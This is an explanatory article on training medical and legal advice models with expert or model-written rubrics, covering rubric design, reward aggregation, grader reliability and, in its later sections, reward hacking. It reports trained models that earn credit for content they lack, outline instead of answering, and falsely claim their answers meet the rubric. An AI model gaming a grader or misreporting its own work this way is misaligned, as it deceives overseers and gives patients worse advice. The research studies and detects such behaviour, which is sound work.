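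Each criterion in a rubric should cover one point, avoid overlapping with other criteria, and include the facts needed to check it. Suppose a patient taking the blood thinner warfarin asks about having a tooth out. The criterion "Tells the patient to keep taking warfarin and to call the dentist" covers two points, so the grading model has to guess how to score an answer that makes only one of them. If a second criterion also mentions calling the dentist, the same sentence in an answer earns points twice. In an eviction rubric, "gives the right deadline" requires the grading model to know the law, so the criterion should state the deadline, as in "gives ten court days as the deadline." Gunjal and colleagues also asked that a reader without expertise be able to check each criterion without looking anything up.

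Negative criteria describe faults. One PRBench criterion takes points off an answer that discusses section 355 of the US tax code when it is irrelevant to the question. Without such a criterion, an answer could list every section that might apply and lose no points for doing so.

PRBench's experts first put each criterion into one of six levels and then chose a number within that level. Critically important criteria, without which the answer fails, get 8 to 10 points. Important ones get 4 to 7, and optional details get 1 to 3. Faults get negative points in the same ranges, down to −10 for an error that makes the answer harmful or invalid. Akyürek and colleagues report that choosing the level first makes the weights less noisy.

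A second expert then reviewed and edited each task and gave the writer feedback. A program checked the criteria against the writing rules. Finally, an independent expert marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree" and agreed with 93.9% of them. This suggests that few criteria were wrong, but approving a finished criterion is much easier than thinking of it. The figure doesn't show whether two lawyers writing from scratch would produce similar rubrics, or whether a rubric left out something important.

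### Turning verdicts into a reward

The grading model gives each criterion a verdict, and the aggregation rule turns the verdicts into one number. The usual rule is a weighted sum, which Gunjal and colleagues write as:

*r* = (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

Here *r* is the reward, *k* is the number of criteria, *w* is a criterion's weight, and *c* is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. This version needs positive weights. If some are negative, the denominator should include only the positive ones, since otherwise a perfect answer could score above 1.

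An assistant might answer the earlier warfarin question, where the extraction is on Friday, like this: "Keep taking your warfarin unless your dentist or the doctor who prescribes it tells you to stop. Call the dentist before Friday and mention that you take it. Ibuprofen will help with any soreness afterwards."

| Criterion (invented) | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient not to stop warfarin unless the dentist or prescribing doctor says so | 8 | met | 8 |
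| Tells the patient to let the dentist know about the warfarin before Friday | 5 | met | 5 |
| Mentions a blood test to check clotting before the extraction | 4 | not met | 0 |
| Says to get urgent help if firm pressure doesn't stop the bleeding | 3 | not met | 0 |
| Tells the patient to stop warfarin for a set number of days | −8 | not met | 0 |
| Recommends ibuprofen or aspirin for the pain | −4 | met | −4 |
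| Reward (9 of 20 positive points) | | | 0.45 |

The answer loses four points for its last sentence because ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely in someone who takes warfarin. Without that sentence, the reward would be 0.65.

Gunjal and colleagues avoid negative weights by rewording faults as things the answer avoids, such as "avoids recommending ibuprofen or aspirin". In the warfarin rubric, this adds 12 points for avoiding errors and raises the total to 32, so the answer scores 21 out of 32, or 0.66. An answer with nothing useful in it now scores 12 out of 32 instead of zero. The change makes no difference to standard GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's spread. Every answer gains the same 12 points and is divided by the same larger total, so both effects cancel.

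A rubric can reward the wrong behavior when a criterion's wording doesn't match the sign of its weight. In the published example from the 20,000 medical questions, the fault criterion in the sodium bicarbonate rubric reads "Does not mention the risks" of correcting too fast and has a weight of −1. But Gunjal and colleagues gave every fault criterion a weight of 0.9 in the weighted sum, assuming that each one described something good. With that wording, a positive weight would reward an answer for leaving out the warning.

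Cutting scores off at zero can also remove information. Akyürek and colleagues follow HealthBench in keeping a model's average score between 0 and 1, which is harmless in a test. But if a developer limited each answer's score this way in training, an answer that recommended ibuprofen (−4) and one that also told the patient to stop warfarin for five days (−12) would both get zero, so training would treat them as equally bad.

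Instead of computing a weighted sum, the grading model can read the whole rubric, with each criterion labeled essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and give the answer one score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation. It removes the need to tune weights, but there is no way to see how the model combined the criteria.

### Whether a grading model marks as an expert would

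Training on expert rubrics depends on the grading model's verdicts, and an early test gave reason for caution. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two answers to questions in their own fields, with 25 questions per field. GPT-4, then a common grading model, judged the same pairs. It agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time, while the dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time. For the psychologists, the figures were 60% and 72%.

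The written explanations partly account for the gap. The experts objected to harmful statements, such as telling people what condition they probably have based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed such statements. It also tended to treat the more detailed answer as the clearer one, while the experts preferred short, plain answers that a patient could follow.

Szymanski and colleagues suspected that models like GPT-4 agree more with lay people than with experts, since developers mostly use lay raters in training. They had ten lay people per field judge the same pairs. The lay people agreed with GPT-4 significantly more under its ordinary instructions than when the prompt told it to act as an expert. The expert prompt had moved GPT-4 four points closer to the experts in both fields. These results fit the suspicion, but the groups were small and GPT-4 is long out of date, so the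 study is weak evidence about the graders developers would use now.

In newer tests, model graders do best when they check one criterion at a time. Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three models mark the same answers to 101 PRBench tasks. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two experts reached 0.59 with each other, while OpenAI's o4-mini reached 0.60 with the experts and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.54. In medicine, OpenAI checked GPT-4.1, the grading model for HealthBench, on 60,896 examples. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues report that it matched or beat the average physician's agreement with colleagues in five of the seven themes.

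Graders do worse when they judge answers as a whole. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), language models made the same blinded head-to-head comparisons as clinical specialists. They generally agreed with the specialists about which AI system was best but differed on the order of the rest. The average correlation with the specialists' rankings was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8, and about zero for a panel combining several models.

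Grading models can also err mostly toward leniency. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) examines answers to medical questions with missing facts. On a sample of 50 items, the stricter of two clinicians judged 52% of the responses appropriate, while the rates from four grading models were 14 to 32 percentage points higher. GPT-5.5 was too lenient 16 times and too strict once. Training with such a grader could make overconfident answers more common.

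Averages from the wider literature hide these differences. In the 13 healthcare studies that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) compares, grading models agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. In one of those studies, the grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) lists 49 studies, of which 13 used no human expert to validate the grader and another 21 used four or fewer.

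Law has had less testing. For *AppellateGen* (2026), a test of writing appeal judgments, four legal experts reviewed 50 cases that a grading model had also marked. Agreement between the experts and the model on whether each answer predicted the outcome correctly had a kappa of 0.45, and their scores for qualities such as legal application and logic had correlations of 0.45 to 0.77. *AppellateGen* calls the kappa substantial, but 0.45 is moderate by the usual convention.

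Based on these results, a developer should have the grader mark single, self-contained criteria, and have experts mark a sample of the same answers before training starts. Gunjal and colleagues found that a rubric also helps with overall scoring. They took about 3,000 HealthBench answers that clinicians had approved and had a model write a worse version of each. Grading models of every size picked the better answer more often when given a rubric, and the smallest models improved most.

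### What training on rubrics achieved

In their main medical experiment, Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o use a reference answer to write a rubric for each of the 20,000 questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, with the smaller GPT-4o-mini grading its answers against the rubrics. For comparison, they trained the same model with the same grader scoring each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The model trained with rubrics scored 0.319 on HealthBench questions, 28% higher than the 0.249 scored by the model trained without them, according to Scale AI, where the researchers worked. The paper itself puts the largest gain at 31%.

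No physician wrote those rubrics, so this experiment tests the rubric format, not physicians' authorship. A checklist for each question worked better as a reward than an overall score alone. A short fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response contains correct information", did worse than question-specific criteria. Implicit aggregation, in which the grader read the checklist and then gave an overall score, worked best. The gain may be partly specific to GPT-4o-mini, which marked both the training and test answers.

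Other teams had also used checklists in training. Gunjal and colleagues group *Checklists Are Better than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) with work on safety, instruction following and creative writing. Its title is not a finding about medical or legal advice.

A smaller experiment by Gunjal and colleagues does compare rubric authors. They trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions, which come with physicians' rubrics, and tested on 1,000 others.

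| What the grading model had when it scored answers in training | Score on 1,000 HealthBench questions |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question and answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

Giving the grader a rubric added about eight points when there was no reference answer and about four when there was one. The model's rubrics did as well as the physicians' only when the model had a reference answer to work from, and in HealthBench clinicians had vetted the ideal answers. Experts' knowledge therefore still seems to matter, but it can come from a good answer instead of a rubric. Training a model to imitate the experts' answers directly worked poorly, with a score of 20.4%.

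The 1.1-point difference between the model's and the physicians' rubrics is too small to show which are better. Elsewhere in the paper, a model that seems to have had the same kind of training with the same kind of rubrics scored 37.2% instead of 35.9%. Single training runs can easily differ by that much.

Gunjal and colleagues also tested removing parts of the rubrics. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%. Removing the importance labels raised it slightly, to 38.8%, and removing the fault criteria left it unchanged. Weights and fault criteria may still be useful in a lawyer's rubric, because a model wrote these rubrics and the researchers suspect that models are bad at foreseeing which mistakes an answer is likely to make. Mismatched wording, as in the bicarbonate example, may also have weakened the fault criteria.

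Ahmadi and colleagues got quite different results when they compared ways of aggregating rubric scores. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the heart questions from the same medical collection and tested it on 500 heart-related HealthBench items. Accuracy was 0.362 before training, 0.396 after training on the weighted sum and 0.412 after training on the implicit score. Two rewards they designed reached 0.498 and 0.502. These give more weight to partial credit on long rubrics, so meeting 17 of 18 criteria earns a higher reward than meeting all the criteria on a five-item rubric.

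Their explanation is that long rubrics go with harder questions, which deserve a bigger training signal. This may be incomplete, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, which would cancel any bonus that multiplied every answer's reward by the same amount. The benefit may come from how the new rewards separate nearly perfect answers from good ones. Together, the two experiments suggest that how rubric scores are aggregated can matter as much as having a rubric.

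Ahmadi and colleagues also asked a practicing clinician to read 56 of the trained model's answers, which few such studies do. The clinician found 61% clinically acceptable and flagged only one incorrect fact, but judged that eight answers (14%) could cause serious or life-threatening harm if a patient acted on them without further clinical input. The summary figure for unsafe answers is below 2%. Context awareness had the lowest rating, 2.6 out of 5. The most common fault was failing to ask for missing information, which occurred in nine answers. Five answers missed an emergency referral, and four gave false reassurance. The clinician didn't rate the model's answers from before training, so the review can't show whether the rubric rewards made these problems better or worse.

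### Substitutes for expert writing

Writing ten or more criteria for every question takes a lot of expert time, and several teams have looked for ways to reduce it. *Compute as Teacher* uses self-written rubrics, which matched physicians' rubrics on two of three models. Other approaches reuse what physicians have already written or combine the work of several models.

For Health-SCORE, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues at the health company Optum grouped physicians' criteria with similar meanings from HealthBench's health data theme. For example, a criterion against changing a patient's details and one against inventing lab results both became part of a general principle of staying faithful to the available evidence. With experts correcting the groups, the team produced 29 reusable criteria. Two experts checked 500 of the assignments of criteria to groups and found 95% of them right.

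For each new question, a model rates how relevant each of the 29 criteria is and keeps only the relevant ones. The grading model then gives +1 for each good criterion an answer meets and −1 for each bad one, and the average is the reward. All criteria count equally, so omitting a heading could lower the reward as much as omitting an allergy.

Choosing the relevant criteria mattered. An eight-billion-parameter model scored 0.345 on health data questions with the chosen criteria and 0.051 with all 29. Models trained with Health-SCORE did better than those trained on rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote for each question, and came close to those trained on the physicians' own rubrics. They also scored best on a separate Chinese benchmark with different rubrics, which is stronger evidence because the 29 criteria came from HealthBench. Communication quality hardly changed.

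Health-SCORE still needs physicians to write thousands of criteria once. A legal developer can't start from HealthBench, which covers medicine. Making criteria more general can also remove details such as a tenant's deadline. If "gives ten court days" becomes "states the correct deadline", the grading model has to determine the legal deadline itself.

*ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, uses no expert writing. Three models from different companies (GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) each wrote 20 to 30 criteria for each question. A fourth model removed faulty criteria, grouped those with the same meaning, and kept only those that all three models had proposed. Each question ended up with at most ten of these criteria, plus two general ones on factual correctness and appropriateness.

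Two medical experts rated 136 criteria from this process and 136 from a single model, covering 17 questions, without knowing which source each came from. Both judged 99% of the agreed criteria clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of the single model's. They saw no clear difference in medical validity, which was nearly perfect in both sets, or in whether the criteria overlapped. Requiring agreement seems to remove irrelevant criteria more than incorrect ones. It can also remove a good criterion that only one model proposed, and it doesn't help when all three models make the same mistake, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

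ConRub-Med also replaces yes-or-no marking, under which an answer that never mentions a needed blood test scores the same as one that says the test is unnecessary. A correct statement earns +1, a missing one 0 and a wrong one −1. When all eight sampled answers to a question get the same reward, the grading model compares them in pairs using a separate prompt, so that GRPO still has a training signal.

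The team trained a four-billion-parameter model, adding one change at a time. The table gives the model's scores out of 100 on HealthBench-Hard (HealthBench's most difficult conversations), MedXpertQA (expert-level medical exam questions) and IFEval (a test of following explicit instructions).

| Training reward in ConRub-Med | HealthBench-Hard | MedXpertQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 6.3 | 16.6 | 87.3 |
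| Criteria from GPT-5 Mini alone | 26.0 | 16.4 | 82.3 |
| Criteria that three models agreed on | 32.7 | 15.1 | 45.3 |
| The same, with −1 for wrong statements | 36.4 | 15.8 | 44.4 |
| The same, with pairwise comparison of ties | 39.0 | 17.0 | 74.7 |

Training on the agreed criteria gave better results on HealthBench-Hard than training on any single model's criteria, and penalizing wrong statements helped further. But exam scores barely moved while the rubric score rose sixfold, so training seems to have taught the model much more about writing answers that meet criteria than about medicine. The drop in instruction following is also a drawback, since a patient who asks for a short answer in simple words may not get one. Each row comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be chance.

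RubricHub (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a large set of model-written rubrics. According to Zhu and colleagues, it pools criteria from several models and refines them in stages, whereas ConRub-Med keeps only the criteria that every model agrees on. Pooling should catch more of the unusual but important points, but it should also let through more useless ones. The ConRub-Med experiments don't show which method works better, because they compare agreed criteria with those of single models and not with a pooled set. They used some of RubricHub's questions, but with newly written criteria.

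### Training on rubrics in law

Akyürek and colleagues offer PRBench for research on reward models but don't train on it themselves. Scale AI, which sells this kind of work, does report a small legal training experiment. It trained a four-billion-parameter open model to analyze court cases and predict their outcomes, using 51 cases for training and 41 for testing. A grading model used a rubric to score each analysis on its use of statutes, coverage of the facts, citations and whether it predicted the right outcome.

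Scale AI reports a score of 79.49 for its trained model, compared with 71.79 before training and 76.92 for GPT-4.1, a much larger model. Scale AI presents this as evidence that a small model trained with a rubric can match or beat a large one. The scores match 31, 28 and 30 correct answers out of 39, so the trained model seems to have beaten GPT-4.1 by one case. GPT-4.1 also had no special training on the task and had seen none of the 51 training cases. Scale AI doesn't say whether lawyers wrote the rubric.

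Predicting who won a decided case is also a different task from advising a tenant, because the grading model can check the prediction against a known outcome. The legal half of PRBench comes closer to testing advice than a dataset of case outcomes does.

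## How a model raises its rubric score without giving better answers

ConRub-Med's rubric scores rose, but its exam scores hardly improved. A rubric score can rise without better answers for two reasons. The grading model may credit an answer with content it doesn't contain, or the rubric may omit things that matter, so that even perfect grading favors a worse answer.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two faults separately. The team works at Scale AI and includes Gunjal, so it was checking a method it had helped to develop. They trained Qwen2.5-7B twice on 12,519 medical questions with model-written rubrics from RubricHub, changing only the grading model. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used in their main medical experiment. The strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more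 to run. They repeated the comparison on science questions in two more runs.

A reference panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and the strong grader on 92.1%.

### Credit for content that isn't there

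When the reward rises, the model may be improving or it may be finding the grader's mistakes. The exploitation rate estimates how much of the latest gain comes from mistakes. Every 25 training steps, the researchers had the model answer the same 300 test questions. They picked out the criteria that the training grader credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of those new credits, counted in rubric points, that all three panel models reject:

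*E* = (*w*₁*N*₁*J*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*N*ₖ*J*ₖ) / (*w*₁*N*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*N*ₖ)

The sums run over every criterion of every test question. For each one, *w* is its weight, *N* is 1 if the training grader has newly credited it, and *J* is 1 if the whole panel agrees that the answer doesn't meet it. If an answer newly earns credit for four criteria worth 8, 5, 4 and 3 points, and the whole panel rejects the last two, the rate is 7 out of 20, or 35%.

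With the weak grader, the rate rose over training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, about two thirds of the points the medical model was newly earning were for things the panel couldn't find in its answers. With the strong grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Medical models with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained with the weak grader also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

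Under the weak grader, the reward kept rising until the end of training, but the panel's score for the same medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36. On HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded, the model trained with the weak grader rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

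The rise in the exploitation rate is more informative than its level. An inconsistent grader can give new credit on a borderline criterion when the answer has hardly changed, which may partly explain why the rate starts as high as 39%. But the rate is a share, so it can also rise when real improvements run out, even if the number of wrong credits stays the same.

The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical experts' verdicts on about 3,200 criteria, using a 0-to-100 agreement score that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. The weak grader scored 76.3, the strong one 80.2 and the panel members between 79.7 and 80.9. On this measure the strong grader is as close to the experts as the panel is, so some of its "wrong" credits may be the panel's errors. The weak grader was only about four points behind the strong one, yet it produced roughly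 seven times as many wrong credits in training. The experts had marked ordinary answers by GPT-4 models, which are much easier to grade correctly than answers that training has shaped around a grader's weak spots.

### Three errors that graders repeat

The researchers collected 53,447 wrong credits across the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence explaining the training grader's mistake, and a smaller model sorted these explanations by type of error. Three types accounted for nearly all the credits, in almost equal shares. These shares hardly changed between the weak and strong graders, between medicine and science, or over the course of training. GPT-5.4 was also on the panel that rejected these credits, so it was explaining disagreements in which it had taken part.

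Mahmoud and colleagues kept medical content out of these sentences, so the examples below are invented. The examples again involve the patient on warfarin who is having a tooth out on Friday.

In 36.0% of the wrong credits, the answer met only part of a compound criterion. For example, the criterion from the previous section requires an answer to tell the patient to stay on warfarin and to call the dentist. A grader may give full points to an answer that says only to call the dentist, and a patient who reads it could stop the drug over the weekend without having been warned against it. The grading instructions had told every grader to require all parts of a criterion, except in lists that begin with "such as" or "including", where one example is enough. So an answer that mentions only fever fully meets "lists warning signs such as heavy bleeding, fever and trouble swallowing".

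In another 34.6% of cases the grader treated implied content as stated. For example, it might accept "Warfarin makes bleeding more likely, so keep gauze nearby and press firmly" as meeting the criterion "Says to get urgent help if firm pressure doesn't stop the bleeding". A dentist could infer the missing advice, but a patient who is still bleeding needs to be told. This group also includes answers that make the right recommendation but omit a reason the criterion asks for, such as "avoid ibuprofen" with no mention of bleeding.

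The remaining 29.4% were loose topical matches. If the criterion requires a blood test to check clotting before the extraction, a grader may accept "your dentist may want a blood count", which is a different test, or even a general remark that people on warfarin need monitoring.

PRBench's rule that each criterion should cover one point would remove many of the compound errors, but not the other two kinds. Sending the grader each criterion in a separate request may not help much either. On medical answers that experts had marked, doing this instead of sending the whole rubric at once changed agreement with the experts by less than 1.5 points.

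### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

An answer can also claim to contain what it lacks. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found this in models they trained on science questions. They first taught a small model to imitate answers from a larger one, which had been shown each question's rubric and told to score as high as possible. They then trained the small model on rubric rewards, with Qwen3-32B as the grader. When asked for a physics derivation, the trained model described a derivation without giving one, and stated that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The grader gave it full marks.

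These claims became more common during training, and after 600 steps a keyword search flagged them in 75.2% of answers. The researchers had the same grader mark the flagged answers again, with instructions to quote supporting text and ignore claims of correctness. The average score across all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. In the original grading, all eight answers had received full marks in 41% of the groups of eight answers to a question, so the rubric scores in those groups no longer differed in a way the model could learn from.

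In a separate run, the model learned to write outlines. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it listed things to discuss, such as performance, and added an instruction to provide a final answer. The grader gave this response 30 out of 30 points. By step 896, a simple rule for spotting such lists flagged 42.6% of the answers, although the rule can also flag legitimate step-by-step advice.

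How often this happens depends on the training. With a different first stage, Wang, Shi and colleagues found such claims in only 1.7% of answers. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) counted closing summaries and self-assessments in 541 answers to an instruction-following test. Before training there were 10, including one outright claim to comply with the instructions. After training on one rubric reward there were 133, including 56 such claims. No other reward in the comparison had an effect on this scale. Neither set of counts comes from medical or legal questions. In the warfarin case, the equivalent would be an answer that ends "This covers when to seek urgent help" without saying when to seek it.

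Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how a deliberate flaw in the reward affects medical answers. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on HealthBench with an ordinary rubric reward, then repeated the training with a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second model detected self-praise in the answer. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after ordinary training and 36.1 after training with the bonus. Since only the bonus differed, it is the likely cause of the lower score, although the comparison rests on one small model.

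The model took about 460 steps to start exploiting the self-praise bonus, but only 68 in another run where the bonus went to answers containing a blessing. Early in training, good answers were less likely than bad ones to contain self-praise, whereas blessings were about equally common in both. The researchers think a habit spreads sooner if it already appears in good answers, because training reinforces the two together. If so, a grader's preference for reassuring phrases or extra caveats, for example, would be among the first weaknesses a medical assistant learned to exploit.

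### What the rubric leaves out

A better grader fixes only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to 500 questions from the medical model trained with the strong grader and from the untrained model. The three panel models judged each pair of answers twice, once with the rubric and once without. They preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't.

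When judging without the rubric, the panel also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The researchers repeated the exercise on HealthBench questions.

| Panel's average score without a rubric (1 to 7) | Untrained, medical test questions | Trained, medical test questions | Untrained, HealthBench | Trained, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
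| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

On the medical test questions, completeness rose by about one point after training, while accuracy fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9. Overall quality, as scored by GPT-5.4, fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak grader and by 0.95 after training with the strong one.

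Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to rubrics mostly rewarding what an answer includes. Presence-based criteria give credit for something the answer contains, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, while absence-based criteria check that it avoids something, such as a false statement or an invented detail. A model sorted the 12,956 criteria attached to the 500 questions and found that presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%. The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench also favor presence-based criteria, but less heavily, at 76.1% to 22.5%.

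| What the criterion checks | Share of weight, training rubrics | Met before training | Met after training | Share of weight, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | 31.6% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | 12.6% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 8.6% |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 18.6% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | 4.7% |
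| Avoids something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | 14.7% |
| Contains no false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | 7.8% |

The biggest improvement was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any answer without knowing any medicine. Fewer answers avoided unwanted content. After training, the panel found that the model met the criteria about false statements slightly more often, but rated it less accurate when judging without a rubric. A single criterion such as "contains no incorrect statements" may therefore be a poor check on a long answer.

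Rubrics put few points on errors because a physician can list what a good answer about warfarin should mention, but can't list every false or irrelevant thing a model might add. The invented warfarin rubric in the previous section puts 12 of its 32 points on errors, far more than a typical training rubric does. An answer that gave the right advice and then a long list of drug interactions, two of them wrong, would still lose no points.

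Answers in this run grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. As the answers to a given question met more presence-based criteria, they tended to get longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more wrong claims (0.20). The share of claims that were wrong, however, was unrelated to how many of these criteria the answers met, so the model made more mistakes because it wrote more. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these are correlations and don't prove that the weighting caused the decline. They did not retrain the model with more weight on absence-based criteria.

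Other evidence also suggests that rubric rewards give models an incentive to add material without improving their answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and checking how the reward changed. Naming an extra checklist item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. The paper attributes the problem more to how the reward adds up separate criteria than to gaps in the rubric, but under either explanation the model gains reward by adding material.

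Length alone can raise a rubric score. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), researchers asked two models for concise, default or detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios, and both models' scores rose with length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model whose answers on the hard part of HealthBench averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The medical model ranked ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 before scores were adjusted for length, but behind them afterward, with 25.3 compared with 41.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32.0 for Claude Opus 5.

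HealthBench is also a set of rubrics, so it can miss the same faults. Training with the strong grader raised the model's HealthBench score from 0.212 to 0.308. But when the panel judged answers without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answer on 57% of the 718 HealthBench questions where it picked a winner both with and without the rubric. Most of the gains in the previous section are HealthBench scores, so they don't by themselves show that the answers improved.

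When the panel scored answers without a rubric, its scores fell less on HealthBench questions than on the medical test questions, possibly because answers to HealthBench questions grew less, from 2,067 characters to 3,444. HealthBench's more balanced rubrics can't explain the difference, because neither the training nor this scoring used them.

### Whether the panel's verdict can be trusted

No physician read the answers in this comparison. The claim that the trained model got worse rests on scores from three language models, and their instructions may have biased the result. The prompt asked them to score conciseness and to score an answer listing many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer the training had encouraged.

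Without such instructions, both models and people often favor longer answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling the length of a medical answer moved it up an average of 1.31 places in the models' rankings. The human raters in *CLR-voyance* (2026) chose the longer of two clinical answers in 98.7% of their decisive verdicts on spine cases and 77.9% on obesity cases. The longer answers mostly came from the model the researchers trained, so the raters may have preferred their content rather than their length. In the obesity comparison with GPT-5, the shorter answer won more often. Still, a panel of physicians with no instructions about length might have rated the trained model higher than the three language models did.

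*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers a partly independent check. It trained models of four and eight billion parameters on RubricHub's medical rubrics, three times each, and two judges compared their answers with those of the same models without rubric training. The judges did not use a rubric. For the smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the version without rubric training in an average of 66% of pairs across the three runs, and GPT-5.6 Luna preferred it in 94%.

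The paper also scored answers on physician-written criteria that were not used in training. It calls this score appropriateness, and the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria coverage. In the smaller model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Told "My baby has a fever", one trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the referral not be buried in a long answer. A language model graded these answers too, but it used the physicians' criteria, so this is the best evidence that the decline doesn't only reflect the judges' taste.

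Both studies are limited by their use of small models and model-written rubrics, and neither included legal questions. A larger model might gain rubric points with fewer mistakes, but Mahmoud and colleagues tested 14- and 32-billion-parameter models only for errors by the weak grader. They also ran each setting only once.

### An early warning from the model's own probabilities

The exploitation rate is expensive to measure because three frontier models have to mark every criterion at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the model in training and the rubrics, with no outside grader.

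At each check, the researchers put a question's rubric into the model's instructions and had it write ten answers. They then computed how probable the model found each of those answers in two situations, first with the rubric still in view and then with only the question. The gap is the difference between the two logarithms, divided by the answer's length in tokens (the small pieces of text that a model produces one at a time) and averaged over 300 questions:

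Δ = average of [ln *P*(answer, given the question) − ln *P*(answer, given the question and rubric)] / length

The gap is normally negative because the model wrote the answers with the rubric in its prompt, and so assigns them a higher probability when the rubric is there. Suppose the typical probability per token is 0.40 with the rubric and 0.30 without it. The gap is then ln(0.30/0.40), or −0.29. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.36, the gap shrinks to −0.11. The model then answers a question without the rubric more as it would with it.

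This works as a yardstick because the model was already good at following a rubric it could see. In the medical run with the weak grader, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when it had the rubric and 0.25 when it didn't. Its score without the rubric never rose above 0.38 during training. The answers written with the rubric in view therefore stayed a high and fairly steady target, and a model stopped getting closer to that target once it started exploiting its grader's mistakes.

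In all four runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97). Under the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking midway through training, at about the time the panel's score peaked. In the medical run, both happened at step 250, while the training reward kept rising. A developer who stopped training there would have lost almost none of the panel's best score.

But the target is still the rubric. Under the strong grader, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, yet the panel disliked that medical model's answers when judging without a rubric. The measure can therefore show when the grader is being fooled, but not when the rubric leaves something out. It may also come too late to catch the effects of an incomplete rubric. In one set of runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the appropriateness score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

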